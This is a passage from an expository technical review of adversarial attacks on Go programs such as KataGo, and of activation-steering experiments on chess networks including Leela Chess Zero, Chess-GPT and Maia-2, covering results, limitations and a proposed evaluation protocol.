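Wang and colleagues also looked for the weakness inside the network by comparing KataGo's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one with the ring broken. The activations were fairly similar at layer 25 but differed strongly in a few channels at layer 26. A channel is a grid with one activation for each point on the board.

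The researchers then gave the closed-ring position to a later version of KataGo that had trained on such positions. The difference between its activations and the original network's resembled the change caused by breaking the ring, and was in mostly the same channels. Retraining seems to have made the network treat a closed ring more like an ordinary group.

This suggests where to try a steering vector but doesn't show that one would work. Wang and colleagues recorded activations without changing them, so the channels might respond to the ring without causing the misjudgement. One could test this by adding the difference at layer 26 and checking whether KataGo then evaluates the ring accurately.

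### Defences that stop only the old attack

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network with just 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU days, it won 47% of games against the same network with 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on later networks and also tested two other defences. The first alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, whose layers mostly combine information from neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. All three defences change the network's weights or replace the network rather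 than steer its activations.

| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Adapted ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
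| After nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research by the institute FAR.AI, reports that the 65% in the first row drops to 27% when KataGo uses 65,536 visits. The program that went through nine rounds also beat all eight adversaries from the earlier rounds. But the separately trained adversary still beat that program with a ring, after training with less than 5% as much computation.

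The gift attack exploits a different mistake. KataGo gives up two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo makes this mistake even though it trained with the rule and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves.

The transformer result makes it unlikely that convolution is the main cause. Without further training, the original adversary still won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an agent that plays only against its equal may never have to learn how rings work.

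*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more encouraging result from a network that mixes the two kinds of layer. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the network reduced the adversary's "attack probability" from 70% to 24%, and it also played better in general. However, these games come from an existing attack, and results with KataGo suggest that an adversary trained against the new network would do better.

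In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it once misjudged, but that the underlying problem is unsolved. There are too many combinations of ring size, eyes and neighbouring groups to cover with examples. KataGo released its own transformer networks in summer 2026. In *Transformers are here*, the analysis service AI Sensei credits them with significantly stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. These are improvements in ordinary play, and strength in ordinary play has been a poor predictor of resistance to adversaries.

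### What a trained attacker measures

If a win counts as 1, a loss counts as 0, and the players draw lots for colours, the game is symmetric before the draw and its value is ½. If KataGo wins only 2.7% of games against the adversary at 4,096 visits, its exploitability is at least 0.473 out of a possible 0.5. KataGo is therefore far from optimal in the worst case, even though it is superhuman.

The effort needed for a successful attack is often more informative than exploitability. An agent that resigns on the first move has an exploitability of 0.5, hardly more than KataGo's. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues compared a player that always folds, which has an exploitability of 1, with a player produced by seven iterations of a CFR variant, which has an exploitability of 1.01. The second player was much harder for their trained attacker to exploit.

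Timbers and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, train an AlphaZero-style attacker whose search takes the frozen agent's replies from that agent's policy output. In small games, where they could compute the exact best response, the attacker usually won at least 95% as much as that response would. In large games it can fall far short. Their attacker won 1.26 big blinds a hand from a reconstruction of Slumbot, a strong program for no-limit Texas hold'em. That is more than the 0.75 a player loses by folding every hand, but an older, simpler method, restricted to checking and calling until the third round of betting, had won 4.02 from the original Slumbot.

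The attacker's training schedule also affects how well it exposes a weakness that already exists. Timbers and colleagues attacked two versions of AlphaZero in Go, both searching 800 positions per move, and won roughly 20% of games against one and 40% against the other. When they instead raised AlphaZero's search gradually from 1 position to 800 during training, the attacker's win rate rose to around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the published graph differently, as 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 positions.

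This also complicates the finding by Timbers and colleagues that the stronger player seemed more exploitable. One version lost 20% of its games to an attacker and the other lost 40%, but the first won only 23% of games against the second. If a better schedule can raise an attacker's win rate so much, the gap may partly reflect how easily each attacker learned. Both win rates are lower bounds on exploitability, so they do not show which version is more exploitable.

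### Room for steering to help

For KataGo at 4,096 visits, the ε bound allows a worst-case gain of nearly half a point per game, so a steering vector could in principle make KataGo safer.

Fixing one vulnerability may not improve an agent's worst-case performance. KataGo without search lost 99.9% of games to the passing adversary. After the new rule fixed that vulnerability, it lost 100% of games to the ring adversary. Training the ring adversary did take more compute, 2,223 GPU days compared with 20.4 for the passing adversary, although the larger figure includes training against KataGo with search.

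A vector meant to repair the ring weakness would probably have to change KataGo's evaluations. If it acts only inside the policy branch, search will still rely on a value output that rates the doomed ring as winning. Such a vector might instead discourage KataGo from forming rings, but search could still select the moves that form them. A vector at layer 26 can affect both the policy and value outputs, but adding it in every position would also change the network's usually good evaluations of ordinary groups. Adding it only when a ring appears would limit the damage, but that requires a reliable ring detector, and an attacker would look for rings that the detector misses.

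Steering could also move the weakness to rings of another size or shape, as retraining did, or create a new weakness. Changes to a network can change which attacks work. Wang and colleagues found that an attack that worked on an early version of KataGo did not transfer well to later versions, and that their final attack did not transfer well to the early version. A vector for a style, such as surrounding enemy groups more often, might also produce more rings.

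### A fair test for a steered agent

Testing the steered agent against the existing adversary, without training it further, can show that the agent is still vulnerable, but a loss for the adversary is little evidence that steering removed the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues report that one of KataGo's defended networks never lost to the original adversary, but after further training against that network, the adversary won 92% of games. The extra training used 8% as much computation as the defence.

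An adversary trained against the unsteered agent can fail against the steered one for trivial reasons. It learned to lure the unsteered agent into a ring, and its search models that agent's replies. A steering vector that changes a few opening moves could disrupt the attack even if the agent misjudges rings as badly as before. The comparison also favors the steered agent, because the adversary never trained against it.

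A fairer test would go as follows:

1. Fix the steering vector, its layer and strength, and the agent's search budget before any attack begins.
2. Train several new adversaries against the steered agent and the same number against the unsteered agent. Use the same starting weights, training schedule and total computation for both groups.
3. Let each adversary query the exact network it is attacking, with the vector switched on for the steered agent.
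4. Play every adversary against both agents, at several levels of search.
5. Repeat the test with a random vector of the same size, and measure the ordinary playing strength of all the agents.

A steered agent needs to be tested against several adversaries, because a single one might happen to settle on a poor strategy and make ineffective steering look successful. In the nine-round experiment, three of the defended programs looked fairly resistant to the adversaries trained against them, but the ninth adversary then beat all three. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had settled on poor strategies.

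The starting weights also affect what an attacker finds. Tseng and colleagues discovered the gift attack by starting from an early adversary that had not yet learned to use rings. Starting from the finished ring adversary takes less compute but makes further ring attacks more likely. Trying both makes sense, as long as each agent faces the same mixture. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch (2021)*, which trained attackers for a two-player version of the board game Diplomacy, offers another option, starting the attacker from the policy and value networks of the agent it is attacking. This requires access to the agent's weights, but it might find weaknesses that a random start would miss.

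Testing at several levels of search matters because an attack that beats an agent with little search may fail when the agent searches more. The separately trained adversary in the nine-round experiment won 81% of games at 512 visits and 4% at 4,096. A steered agent tested at only one of these settings could look very vulnerable or nearly safe.

Playing every adversary against both agents helps to show what the vector did.

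| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The old adversary still beats the steered agent | The original hole is open |
| The old adversary loses, but wins again after more training, with another kind of ring | The hole has moved |
| A new adversary beats the steered agent but not the unsteered one | Steering may have opened a new hole |
| A new adversary beats both agents in the same way | Both agents share a hole that steering did not close |
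| New adversaries beat the unsteered agent but not the steered one | Steering has made attacks more expensive |

Even the last result would not prove that the steered agent's worst case has improved, since an attacker trained with more computation or a better method might still defeat it. It would be most useful to plot, for each agent, the attackers' win rate against the computation used to train them. *Beyond Reasoning (2025)* makes a simpler comparison for Solly, an agent that plays Liar's Poker. Attackers trained against a frozen early version won about 1 unit per round, and attackers trained against more advanced versions won about 0.25. The study trained a separate attacker for each seat at the table, which in Go would mean one for Black and one for White.

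The compute required is a serious obstacle. If each adversary used as much as the original ring adversary, training three per agent would take about 13,300 GPU days in total, compared with a little over 15,000 for KataGo's own network. A pilot could attack both agents without search, a setting in which the passing adversary needed only about 20 GPU days, and move on to search if the vector seemed to help.

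No published study appears to have run such a test on an activation-steered agent, in Go or any other game. In the closest experiments, adversaries attack agents that have been retrained, given a different architecture or given a new rule about passing. These experiments show that a repair can easily look complete when it is tested only against the old attacker, but they don't show whether a steering vector can make a Go program harder to beat.

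## Leela Chess Zero steered away from safe moves

In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (August 2025), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek traced how the move preferences of Leela's network, a strong self-play network, change from layer to layer. The revised version, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adds an experiment in which changing the network's activations with a single steering vector makes it play less cautiously. Without search, the steered network solves 92.4% of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 88.6% for the unsteered network. It is unknown whether the steered network would also win more games.

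### Reading a move from every layer

Normally only the last of Leela's 15 layers feeds the policy output. To find out which move the network would play if it stopped earlier, Sandmann and colleagues used the logit lens, which connects an intermediate layer directly to the policy output. Each layer in Leela adds its own contribution to the activations and then rescales the sum. To read layer 9, the researchers set the contributions of all later layers to zero but kept the rescaling, so that the activations reached the policy output in roughly the form it normally receives. This method needs no extra training. A decoder trained to predict the network's final move would be less useful because the training would mask disagreements between layers.

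Each readout is a complete strategy, so it can play games. The researchers held a tournament in which every pair of readouts played from 200 openings, once with each colour.

| Moves read after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (the full network) | 2268 |

The layers are numbered from 0, so layer 13 is the second to last. Playing strength rises almost steadily with depth, but individual moves gain and lose favor from layer to layer. Until about layer 12, a layer's ranking of the legal moves has little to do with the final ranking.

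### Forgotten puzzles

A Lichess puzzle is a position from a real game in which one move wins. Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the winning move is the network's top choice at some intermediate layer but not in its final output. In one of their examples, White can sacrifice a rook with check and win the queen on the next move. The full network moves the king instead.

| Moves read after | Rook sacrifice | King move |
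|---|---|---|
| Layer 10 | 82.7% | 0.3% |
| Layer 12 | 80.7% | 6.2% |
| Layer 13 | 50.8% | 30.4% |
| Layer 14 (the full network) | 31.6% | 53.0% |

The network's value output gives White a 99.5% chance of winning after the sacrifice and 0.9% after the king move. But it produces these figures only when it receives the resulting positions as input, which never happens without search.

The researchers collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and, for comparison, 23,601 that the network solves. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if the network gives more than 50% probability to each of its own later moves in the solution, so that it could finish the combination if it played the first move. They also found forgotten puzzles in every other Leela network they examined.

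However, an early layer can rank the correct move first by luck. In the example, the rook sacrifice already has a probability of 53% after the first layer, probably because it captures something. The network has only forgotten a solution in an interesting sense if it had computed why the move wins.

### Look-ahead inside the network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found that Leela's network works out future moves in some positions. They used puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version does not. While the network processed a puzzle, they replaced its activations on one square with those from a slightly altered position, then measured how much the probability of the correct move fell.

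The square where the player's second move will land was unusually important. Replacing its activations at layer 10 had, on average, the same effect as cutting the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%. The researchers also found an attention head in layer 12 that carries information from this square to the square of the immediate move. A simple probe could predict the player's second move with 92% accuracy. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) followed the look-ahead up to seven moves deep and found that it varies a lot with the position.

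Sandmann and colleagues repeated these tests on forgotten puzzles. A probe still predicted the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In the layer 12 head, they also cut the single connection that carries information back from the future square. Among forgotten puzzles where the network showed signs of look-ahead and ranked the correct move first at layer 13, the move lost first place in 29.9% of cases. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had the same effect in 9.8% of cases.

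So in a sizable share of forgotten puzzles, the network calculates the combination and then plays something else. The 29.9% is a lower bound, because the information can also take other paths through the network. But in some of the remaining cases, the middle layers may simply favor captures.

### Building a vector against safe play

Among forgotten puzzles, 98.3% have solutions that start with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, but the network plays a quiet move in 68.3%. This suggested that the late layers have a general bias toward safety. The researchers measured this bias with the hand-written evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, a chess engine from 2016. Four of these terms concern safety: the player's own king safety, the vulnerability of the opponent's king, the player's threats and the opponent's threats.

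Early and middle layers tend to favor moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Later layers increasingly favor moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. The researchers steered against this preference for safer moves to test whether it causes the mistakes.

1. **Score the policy.** For a concept c, such as king safety, compute the average change that the network's move would make:

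   C = Σ over legal moves m of π(m) · [c(position after m) − c(position now)]

Here π(m) is the probability the full network gives move m. Suppose it gives 0.6 to a quiet move that raises king safety by 10 points and 0.4 to a sacrifice that lowers it by 30. Then C = 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6.

2. **Take the gradient.** At the chosen layer, calculate how a small change in each activation would change C. In the example, the gradient points toward activations that shift probability from the sacrifice to the quiet move.

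3. **Average it.** Repeat this for 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, and average over the positions and the 64 squares. This leaves one vector of 768 numbers, which owes nothing to any puzzle.

4. **Set the scale.** Rescale the vector to length 1 and call it v. Let N be the average length of the layer's activations on a square. On every square of every position, replace the activations h by

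   h + α · N · v

   so that α = 0.5 adds a vector half as long as typical activations.

5. **Choose the strength.** Try 12 values of α between −1.5 and 1.5 at each layer. Pick the best on a random half of 10,000 puzzles, measure the solve rate on the other half, and repeat with 200 random splits.

6. **Compare with chance.** Put 50 random vectors through the same procedure.

Positive values of each term are good for the player, so a negative α for "opponent threats" makes the network do less to remove the threats against it.

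### Puzzles gained and lost

This setting, applied at layer 13, worked best. With it, the network solved 92.4% of the held-out puzzles, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points across splits. Picking the best of many concepts and layers could have inflated the figure, so Sandmann and colleagues also chose the concept, layer and strength together on one half of the puzzles. The network still solved 92.3% of the other half. The chosen concept was a safety term in all 200 splits, and it was opponent threats at layer 13 in 180 of them.

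With α fixed at −0.5, the steered network solved 519 puzzles that the unsteered network had failed (about 45% of its failures) and failed 129 that it had solved (about 1.5% of its successes). The steered network also solved 71.7% of the separate set of forgotten puzzles, which was not used to choose the setting. This second test could only show gains, because the unsteered network fails every puzzle in the set.

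The safety vectors did much better than the average random vector, so the improvement does not come from disturbing the network in an arbitrary direction. A more plausible explanation is that the vectors simply favor captures and checks, which begin most puzzle solutions. The researchers measured how closely each of 31 Stockfish terms tracks such moves. Terms that track them more closely did tend to steer better, with a correlation of about 0.4, but three of the four safety terms did clearly better than this relationship predicts. The fourth, the player's own king safety, did only slightly better than predicted and helped only in the last layers.

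The steered network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the vector seems to make it more tactical in general, not just better at recovering forgotten solutions. Steering at layer 2 with a vector for the vulnerability of the opponent's king worked nearly as well, with 92.1% solved, though it lost 186 puzzles. Among the forgotten puzzles recovered this way, about three quarters of the improvement arose in the final layer, which fits the idea that this layer had been overriding the solution.

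### What search does to the same positions

Leela normally plays with search, which finds most of these moves without steering. The next table shows how often the engine played the correct first move at different search budgets. In the two columns marked "layer 13 policy", the policy comes from layer 13 instead of the full network, and the value output is unchanged.

| Positions searched | Forgotten puzzles, full network | Forgotten puzzles, layer 13 policy | Solved puzzles, full network | Solved puzzles, layer 13 policy |
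|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% | 100% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 99.98% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | >99.99% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | >99.99% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 100% | 99.97% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 100% | 99.99% |

A low probability for the correct move delays the search but doesn't stop it from finding the move. The value output gives the player an average winning chance of 21.6% in the starting position of a forgotten puzzle and 75.6% after the correct move. Once the search tries that move, the high evaluation leads it to visit the move more often.

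The steered network solves 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, roughly as many as the ordinary engine solves by searching between 8 and 32 positions. When the engine searches 800 positions, it fails on only about 2% of them, which leaves little for steering to fix.

Sandmann and colleagues report no searches with the steered network. Adding a vector at layer 13 also changes the value output, and the search finds the sacrifice because the network accurately values the positions that follow it. In the full engine, this kind of steering can therefore help little on forgotten puzzles and could make the search worse.

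Leela probably made the original mistake because it had learned a preference for safety that works in most positions but not in these. The training procedure itself doesn't seem to have favored the safe move. Leela's policy output learns to match the results of search, and when the researchers ran the self-play search from training on each forgotten puzzle, it gave an average of 93.1% of its visits to the correct move. Training would therefore have pushed the network toward the solution if such positions had come up.

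### Why better puzzle scores may not mean better play

On one reading, steering corrected an error. The missed moves win, training would have rewarded them, and the value output is more favorable for the position after the correct move in 97% of forgotten puzzles. A network that misses forced wins is not near-optimal, so the ε bound allows its worst-case result to improve.

The other reading is that the puzzles are a one-sided sample. Every puzzle is designed to have a winning move, and in many that move is a sacrifice. The forgotten set is especially selective because it leaves out puzzles that a weaker network can solve. When Jenner and colleagues applied this filter, the share of puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move rose from 47% to 83%, mostly because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. No puzzle in either set tests whether the network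 avoids a sacrifice that looks promising but loses.

On the general set, steering adds 0.039 correct solutions per puzzle. For a rough estimate of its overall effect, suppose a game contains one position like these puzzles and 39 ordinary ones, and that a new mistake does as much harm as a solved puzzle does good. Steering then lowers the network's overall result if it causes a mistake in more than one ordinary position in a thousand. The vector is active in all of them, and it is large, at half the length of typical activations.

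Whether riskier play gains more than it loses depends on the opponent. If chess is a draw with best play, a winning combination can only arise after an opponent's mistake. Weak opponents make more of these mistakes than strong ones, and they are also more likely to respond badly to an unsound sacrifice, which a strong opponent will punish.

Steering Leela away from safe moves might weaken its play. Read out at layer 13, the network solves 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles, and at the final layer it solves none of them. Yet the final layer adds about 600 Elo points in games. This doesn't test steering, because removing the final layer removes everything it does, not just its preference for safety, but it shows that a change can recover many sacrifices and still come with much weaker play.

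Full games would settle at least part of the question, but the steered network played none in the study. Only the unsteered network and the readouts from its layers played in the tournament and on Lichess, and the appendices on steering report only puzzle results. Poupart and colleagues, who steered chess networks trained on human games, also used puzzles to score their steering.

A match between the steered and unsteered networks from the same 200 openings would be an easy next step because the tournament setup already exists. It would show whether steering helps against one particular opponent. Measuring the worst case would still require training new adversaries, as in Go.

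### Human concepts in deeper layers

The steering vector is based on a human idea of safety, and strong networks may not organise chess the way humans do. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) trained probes to look for six human concepts, such as knight outposts and control of the center, in the activations of an 18-layer chess network. They did not steer the network, which plays at grandmaster level without search but learned from Stockfish's evaluations instead of self-play.

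In the early layers, the best probes recognised the concepts with about 80–85% accuracy. By layer 15, their accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65%. Probes trained on standard chess also did worse on positions from Chess960, a variant with shuffled starting pieces. For example, accuracy for knight outposts fell from 84% to 72%. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the representations that win games diverge from human ones as the network gets deeper.

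If so, steering toward a human concept in a late layer could weaken the network's play in two ways. The vector may overlap with features the network uses for something else, so adding it disturbs unrelated calculations. The vector may also work as intended and still make the moves worse, because human concepts are rules of thumb, and a move that improves king safety, for example, may miss the only chance to win.

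The second problem seems more relevant to Leela. A gradient vector doesn't require the network to represent king safety, because the method looks for any change in the activations that produces moves with higher scores on Stockfish's formula. If fading concepts were the main obstacle, steering should also work worse in late layers than in early ones. In Leela, steering on puzzles worked well in both early and late layers and had the least effect in the middle layers.

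The fading may not be universal either. Schut and colleagues found concept vectors in AlphaZero using a method similar to that of Lomasov and colleagues and the same collection of strategic test positions. These vectors correctly ordered 92% of unseen cases at the last layer before the policy and value branches split, and 90% inside the policy branch. A concept may also become harder to probe because the network has already used it to choose a move, so it no longer has to be kept in a simple form.

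Schut and colleagues compared AlphaZero's choices with those of four grandmasters and found that AlphaZero is more inclined to put space and piece activity ahead of material and early king safety. In one line it gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, with no immediate win, because the opposing king will remain exposed. A steering vector that pushed AlphaZero toward the human view of king safety would make choices like this one less likely.

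Amplifying a human concept can still help where the concept applies. When Schut and colleagues strengthened a concept vector in AlphaZero, it solved more test positions involving that concept, and the vectors that best separated positions with and without the concept helped most. But those positions were chosen because the concept leads to the right move, so this result has the same limitation as Leela's puzzle scores.

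## Chess networks trained on human games and steered toward stronger play

A network can also learn chess by predicting human moves. It learns people's mistakes along with their good moves, and its training doesn't reward winning. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, had several such networks play 1,000 games each, without search, against Stockfish limited to a rating of 2000. On this scale, Maia-2 rated 1657, Chess-GPT 1873 and Maia-3 2271, while a network trained on engine evaluations instead of human moves reached 2584. A full-strength engine would win practically every game against Maia-2 or Chess-GPT, so the ε bound allows their worst case to improve by nearly half a point per game, whereas it leaves a near-optimal agent almost no room to improve.

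### The Chess-GPT skill vector

Karvonen (2024) trained Chess-GPT, a small language model, on the text of 16 million human games from Lichess (*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*). The network reads the moves so far as a string of characters and predicts the next character. It never receives the rules or a picture of the board. Karvonen trained 8-layer and 16-layer versions.

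Strong and weak players make different moves from the same position, so predicting moves well depends partly on knowing how skilled the players are. Karvonen trained a probe to tell from the activations whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the 16-layer network, compared with 69.3% on a network with random weights.

The skill vector is the difference between the average activations in 2,000 games by strong players and in 2,000 games by weak players. The steered network adds the vector at several layers, at every character. (In practice Karvonen put it into a bias term, which is one of the network's parameters, but the effect on the activations is the same.)

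The opponent was Stockfish 16 at its lowest level, rated about 1300. Each entry in the table covers 5,000 games and counts a draw as half a win. "Randomised" games began after 20 random moves.

| Network and starting position | No vector | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, randomised | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
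| 8 layers, randomised | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

From the normal starting position, adding the vector strengthens the larger network by only about 23 Elo points and the smaller one by about 36. These gains are too large to be chance, but Karvonen reports the best of several settings, which probably overstates them a little. Subtracting the vector weakens both networks by about 490 points. From randomised positions, adding the vector strengthens the larger network by about 230 points and the smaller one by about 155.

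Karvonen argues that the network wins less often after 20 random moves because they look like beginners' play, so it predicts more beginners' moves. In support of this, the skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 randomised games as low-skill. Adding the vector moves the activations back toward those seen in strong players' games and restores about half of the lost win rate. Karvonen's blog post *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* does not establish whether the vector is too crude to restore the rest or the network is actually worse at playing such strange positions.

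Steering has less skill to restore in normal games. The average rating in the training games is 1,690, which Karvonen believes is above the network's own level. If so, the network is already imitating players at least as good as itself.

### Stronger play from a change in how moves are chosen

Chess networks trained to imitate human players can gain strength without any change to their activations. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained one transformer only on games by players rated up to 1000 and another only on games by players rated up to 1300. Both reached a rating of about 1500 when they almost always played their most probable move.

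The networks did not surpass the players they had learned from when they drew moves at random from the learned probabilities. A perfect imitator that samples this way is in effect picking a random player from the training data for each move, so the average quality of its moves is the average over those players, which can't exceed that of the best one. Always playing the most probable move works more like a majority vote, in which a blunder that only a few players would make is outvoted. This is the same operation as purification in poker and helps for a similar reason.

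A skill vector might work partly by making the network's move probabilities more lopsided, which would have an effect similar to always playing the most probable move. A fair comparison therefore has to include an unsteered network that plays this way.

### Maia-2 at a beginner's rating

Maia-2 predicts which move a human of a given rating would play. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) trained it on 169 million games, with both players' ratings as inputs. It sorts ratings into 11 groups, from the weakest players to those above 2000, and uses the same weights for all of them. Changing the rating changes the predicted moves but is not an activation intervention, because the rating is an ordinary input like the position of the pieces.

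To investigate why Maia-2 plays worse at low ratings, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, tested whether the network still represents facts that matter, such as an undefended piece. They trained probes for 172 simple chess concepts. The probes averaged about 96% accuracy, and this hardly changed with the rating. Even probes trained at the highest rating were about 93% accurate at the lowest. At a beginner's rating, then, the network still represents that a piece is under attack but often plays a move that ignores it.

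Jiao and colleagues then tried to make the network use this information. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations in the second of Maia-2's two transformer blocks and found the features that best indicated each concept. In positions where a concept mattered, they multiplied 1 to 20 of its features by a factor of 2 to 20, converted the result back into activations and let the network continue. As a control, they did the same with random features. They also retrained the network's output layer separately for each concept, which is an intervention on weights rather than activations.

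The table shows how often the network's top choice was the best move.

| Rating given to Maia-2 | Unsteered | Random features | Concept features | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

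Steering with concept features also lowered the blunder rate from 52.5% to 32.1%. This rate depends only on the network's top move, so more lopsided probabilities can't explain the improvement.

Retraining the output layer shows that the final activations contain information about the best move that steering did not use. This layer only combines those activations linearly, so the information it needs must already be in them. When Jiao and colleagues trained it only on activations produced at the highest rating, it still found the best move 80.0% of the time at ratings below 1200.

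### How the choice of positions inflates the gain

Jiao and colleagues ran Maia-2 on Lichess positions at all 11 ratings. They kept the 2.28 million positions where the network chose a wrong move at the lowest rating, switched to the best move at some higher rating and never switched back. They then narrowed these to the 1.15 million where the move chosen at the lowest rating was a blunder, a move that reduces the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. For the steering tests, they used a position only if the best move also addressed the concept in question and the blunder did not.

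At the lowest rating, the unsteered network is therefore wrong in every position by design. The 14.4% in the table comes entirely from the other rating group below 1200, where the network is right about 29% of the time. Steering at the lowest rating can correct mistakes but cannot replace a correct move with a wrong one. At the highest rating, the network is always right before steering. The blunder rates have the same bias because they cover only the ratings at which the unsteered network had not yet settled on the best move.

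When the original move is a known blunder, almost any change of move is likely to help. Random features, which give an idea of the size of this effect, lowered the blunder rate from 52.5% to 47.3%, about a quarter of the improvement from concept features.

Such positions are also a minority. Tang and colleagues found that Maia-2 switches once from a wrong move to the best one in about 22% of positions. If half of those start with a blunder, as in the later study, about 11% of all positions qualify before the filter for concepts. In the group below 1200, steering adds 28 best moves per 100 selected positions, or about 3 per 100 positions overall. Steering would cancel that gain if it replaced the best move with a worse one in more than about 3.5% of the other positions.

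The retrained output layers give some reason to worry about this. In every rating group except the lowest, a layer trained for one concept did worse on average than the original layer in positions that depended on other concepts. Jiao and colleagues did not run this test on feature steering, but it also requires knowing which concept matters. They chose which features to amplify, and how strongly, separately for each concept and rating, so a system using feature steering in a game would have to make that choice before every move.

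Better moves in selected positions also don't measure exploitability. The steered Maia-2 played no games in this study, and no opponent searched for its weaknesses. The skill vector improved Chess-GPT's results in full games, but those results are almost no evidence about its worst case. A full-strength engine would still beat it almost every time, so its exploitability stays close to the maximum.

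### How strongly a chess transformer can be edited

A vector that is too strong makes Chess-GPT output illegal moves and eventually random characters. Karvonen therefore accepted a skill vector only if at least 98% of the network's moves remained legal.

Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, measured this limit in another transformer trained on human games. They trained probes to read from the activations which piece stands on each square. They then took the piece that the network was most likely to move and steered against the probe's direction for it, so that the network would play as if the piece were gone. The edit replaces the activations h by

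h + η · (‖LayerNorm(h)‖ / ‖u‖) · u

where u is the probe's direction with its sign reversed, LayerNorm rescales the activations to a standard size, and η is the strength. An edit succeeds to the extent that the network gives its probability to moves that are legal without the piece.

With η = 0.3, edits succeeded about 92% of the time after the first move. The best strength at move x was approximately

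0.3 + 0.7·e^(−x)

or about 0.56 at move 1, 0.39 at move 2 and 0.30 from move 6 or so. The range of strengths that worked also became narrower as the game went on. Davis and Sukthankar suspect that activations carry more detailed information later in a game, which a strong edit overwrites. A fixed strength, like the one in Karvonen's experiments, could therefore be too weak early in a game or too strong later.

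The direction of an edit matters far more than its size. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, a larger study with η = 0.5, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) found that a random vector of the same length as the probe's left the network's top choice unchanged 98.75% of the time. The probe's direction changed the top choice almost every time, and 88.8% of the probability went to moves that were legal without the piece, compared with 41% when there was no edit. Edits based on sparse autoencoders barely improved on the 41%. Values of η well above 5 produced nonsense.

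A direction that can be used to detect a concept accurately does not always steer the network well. In the preprint of the same study, the probes were most accurate at layers 7 and 8, but edits worked best at layers 3 to 7. By the later layers, the network has probably already used its record of the board to choose a move.

These limits concern only whether moves are legal, and a legal move can still be terrible. Play may get worse at steering strengths well below those that produce illegal moves. An AlphaZero-style agent gives probabilities only to legal moves, so illegal moves can't be used to detect an overly strong vector, and the damage would show up only in the agent's results.

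### Unused ability matters more than distance from perfect play

Chess-GPT plays very far from optimally in both of Karvonen's settings, yet the same vector raises the larger network's win rate by less than 3 percentage points from the normal starting position and by more than 26 from randomised ones. This is probably because the network plays well below its own ability after random moves, and the vector recovers part of the difference but can't add chess knowledge that the network never learned.

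Similarly, steering corrects about a third of Maia-2's errors in the selected positions at ratings below 1200, but only an eighth at 1800–1999. At a low rating, the network imitates players who overlook things that its own activations represent.

Self-play leaves less ability unused than training on human games does, because it keeps adjusting the policy toward the moves that search selects. It can still leave some unused. For example, Leela solved some puzzles only when Sandmann and colleagues steered it away from safe moves. How much a skill vector can improve play therefore depends on how much of the network's existing ability is unused.

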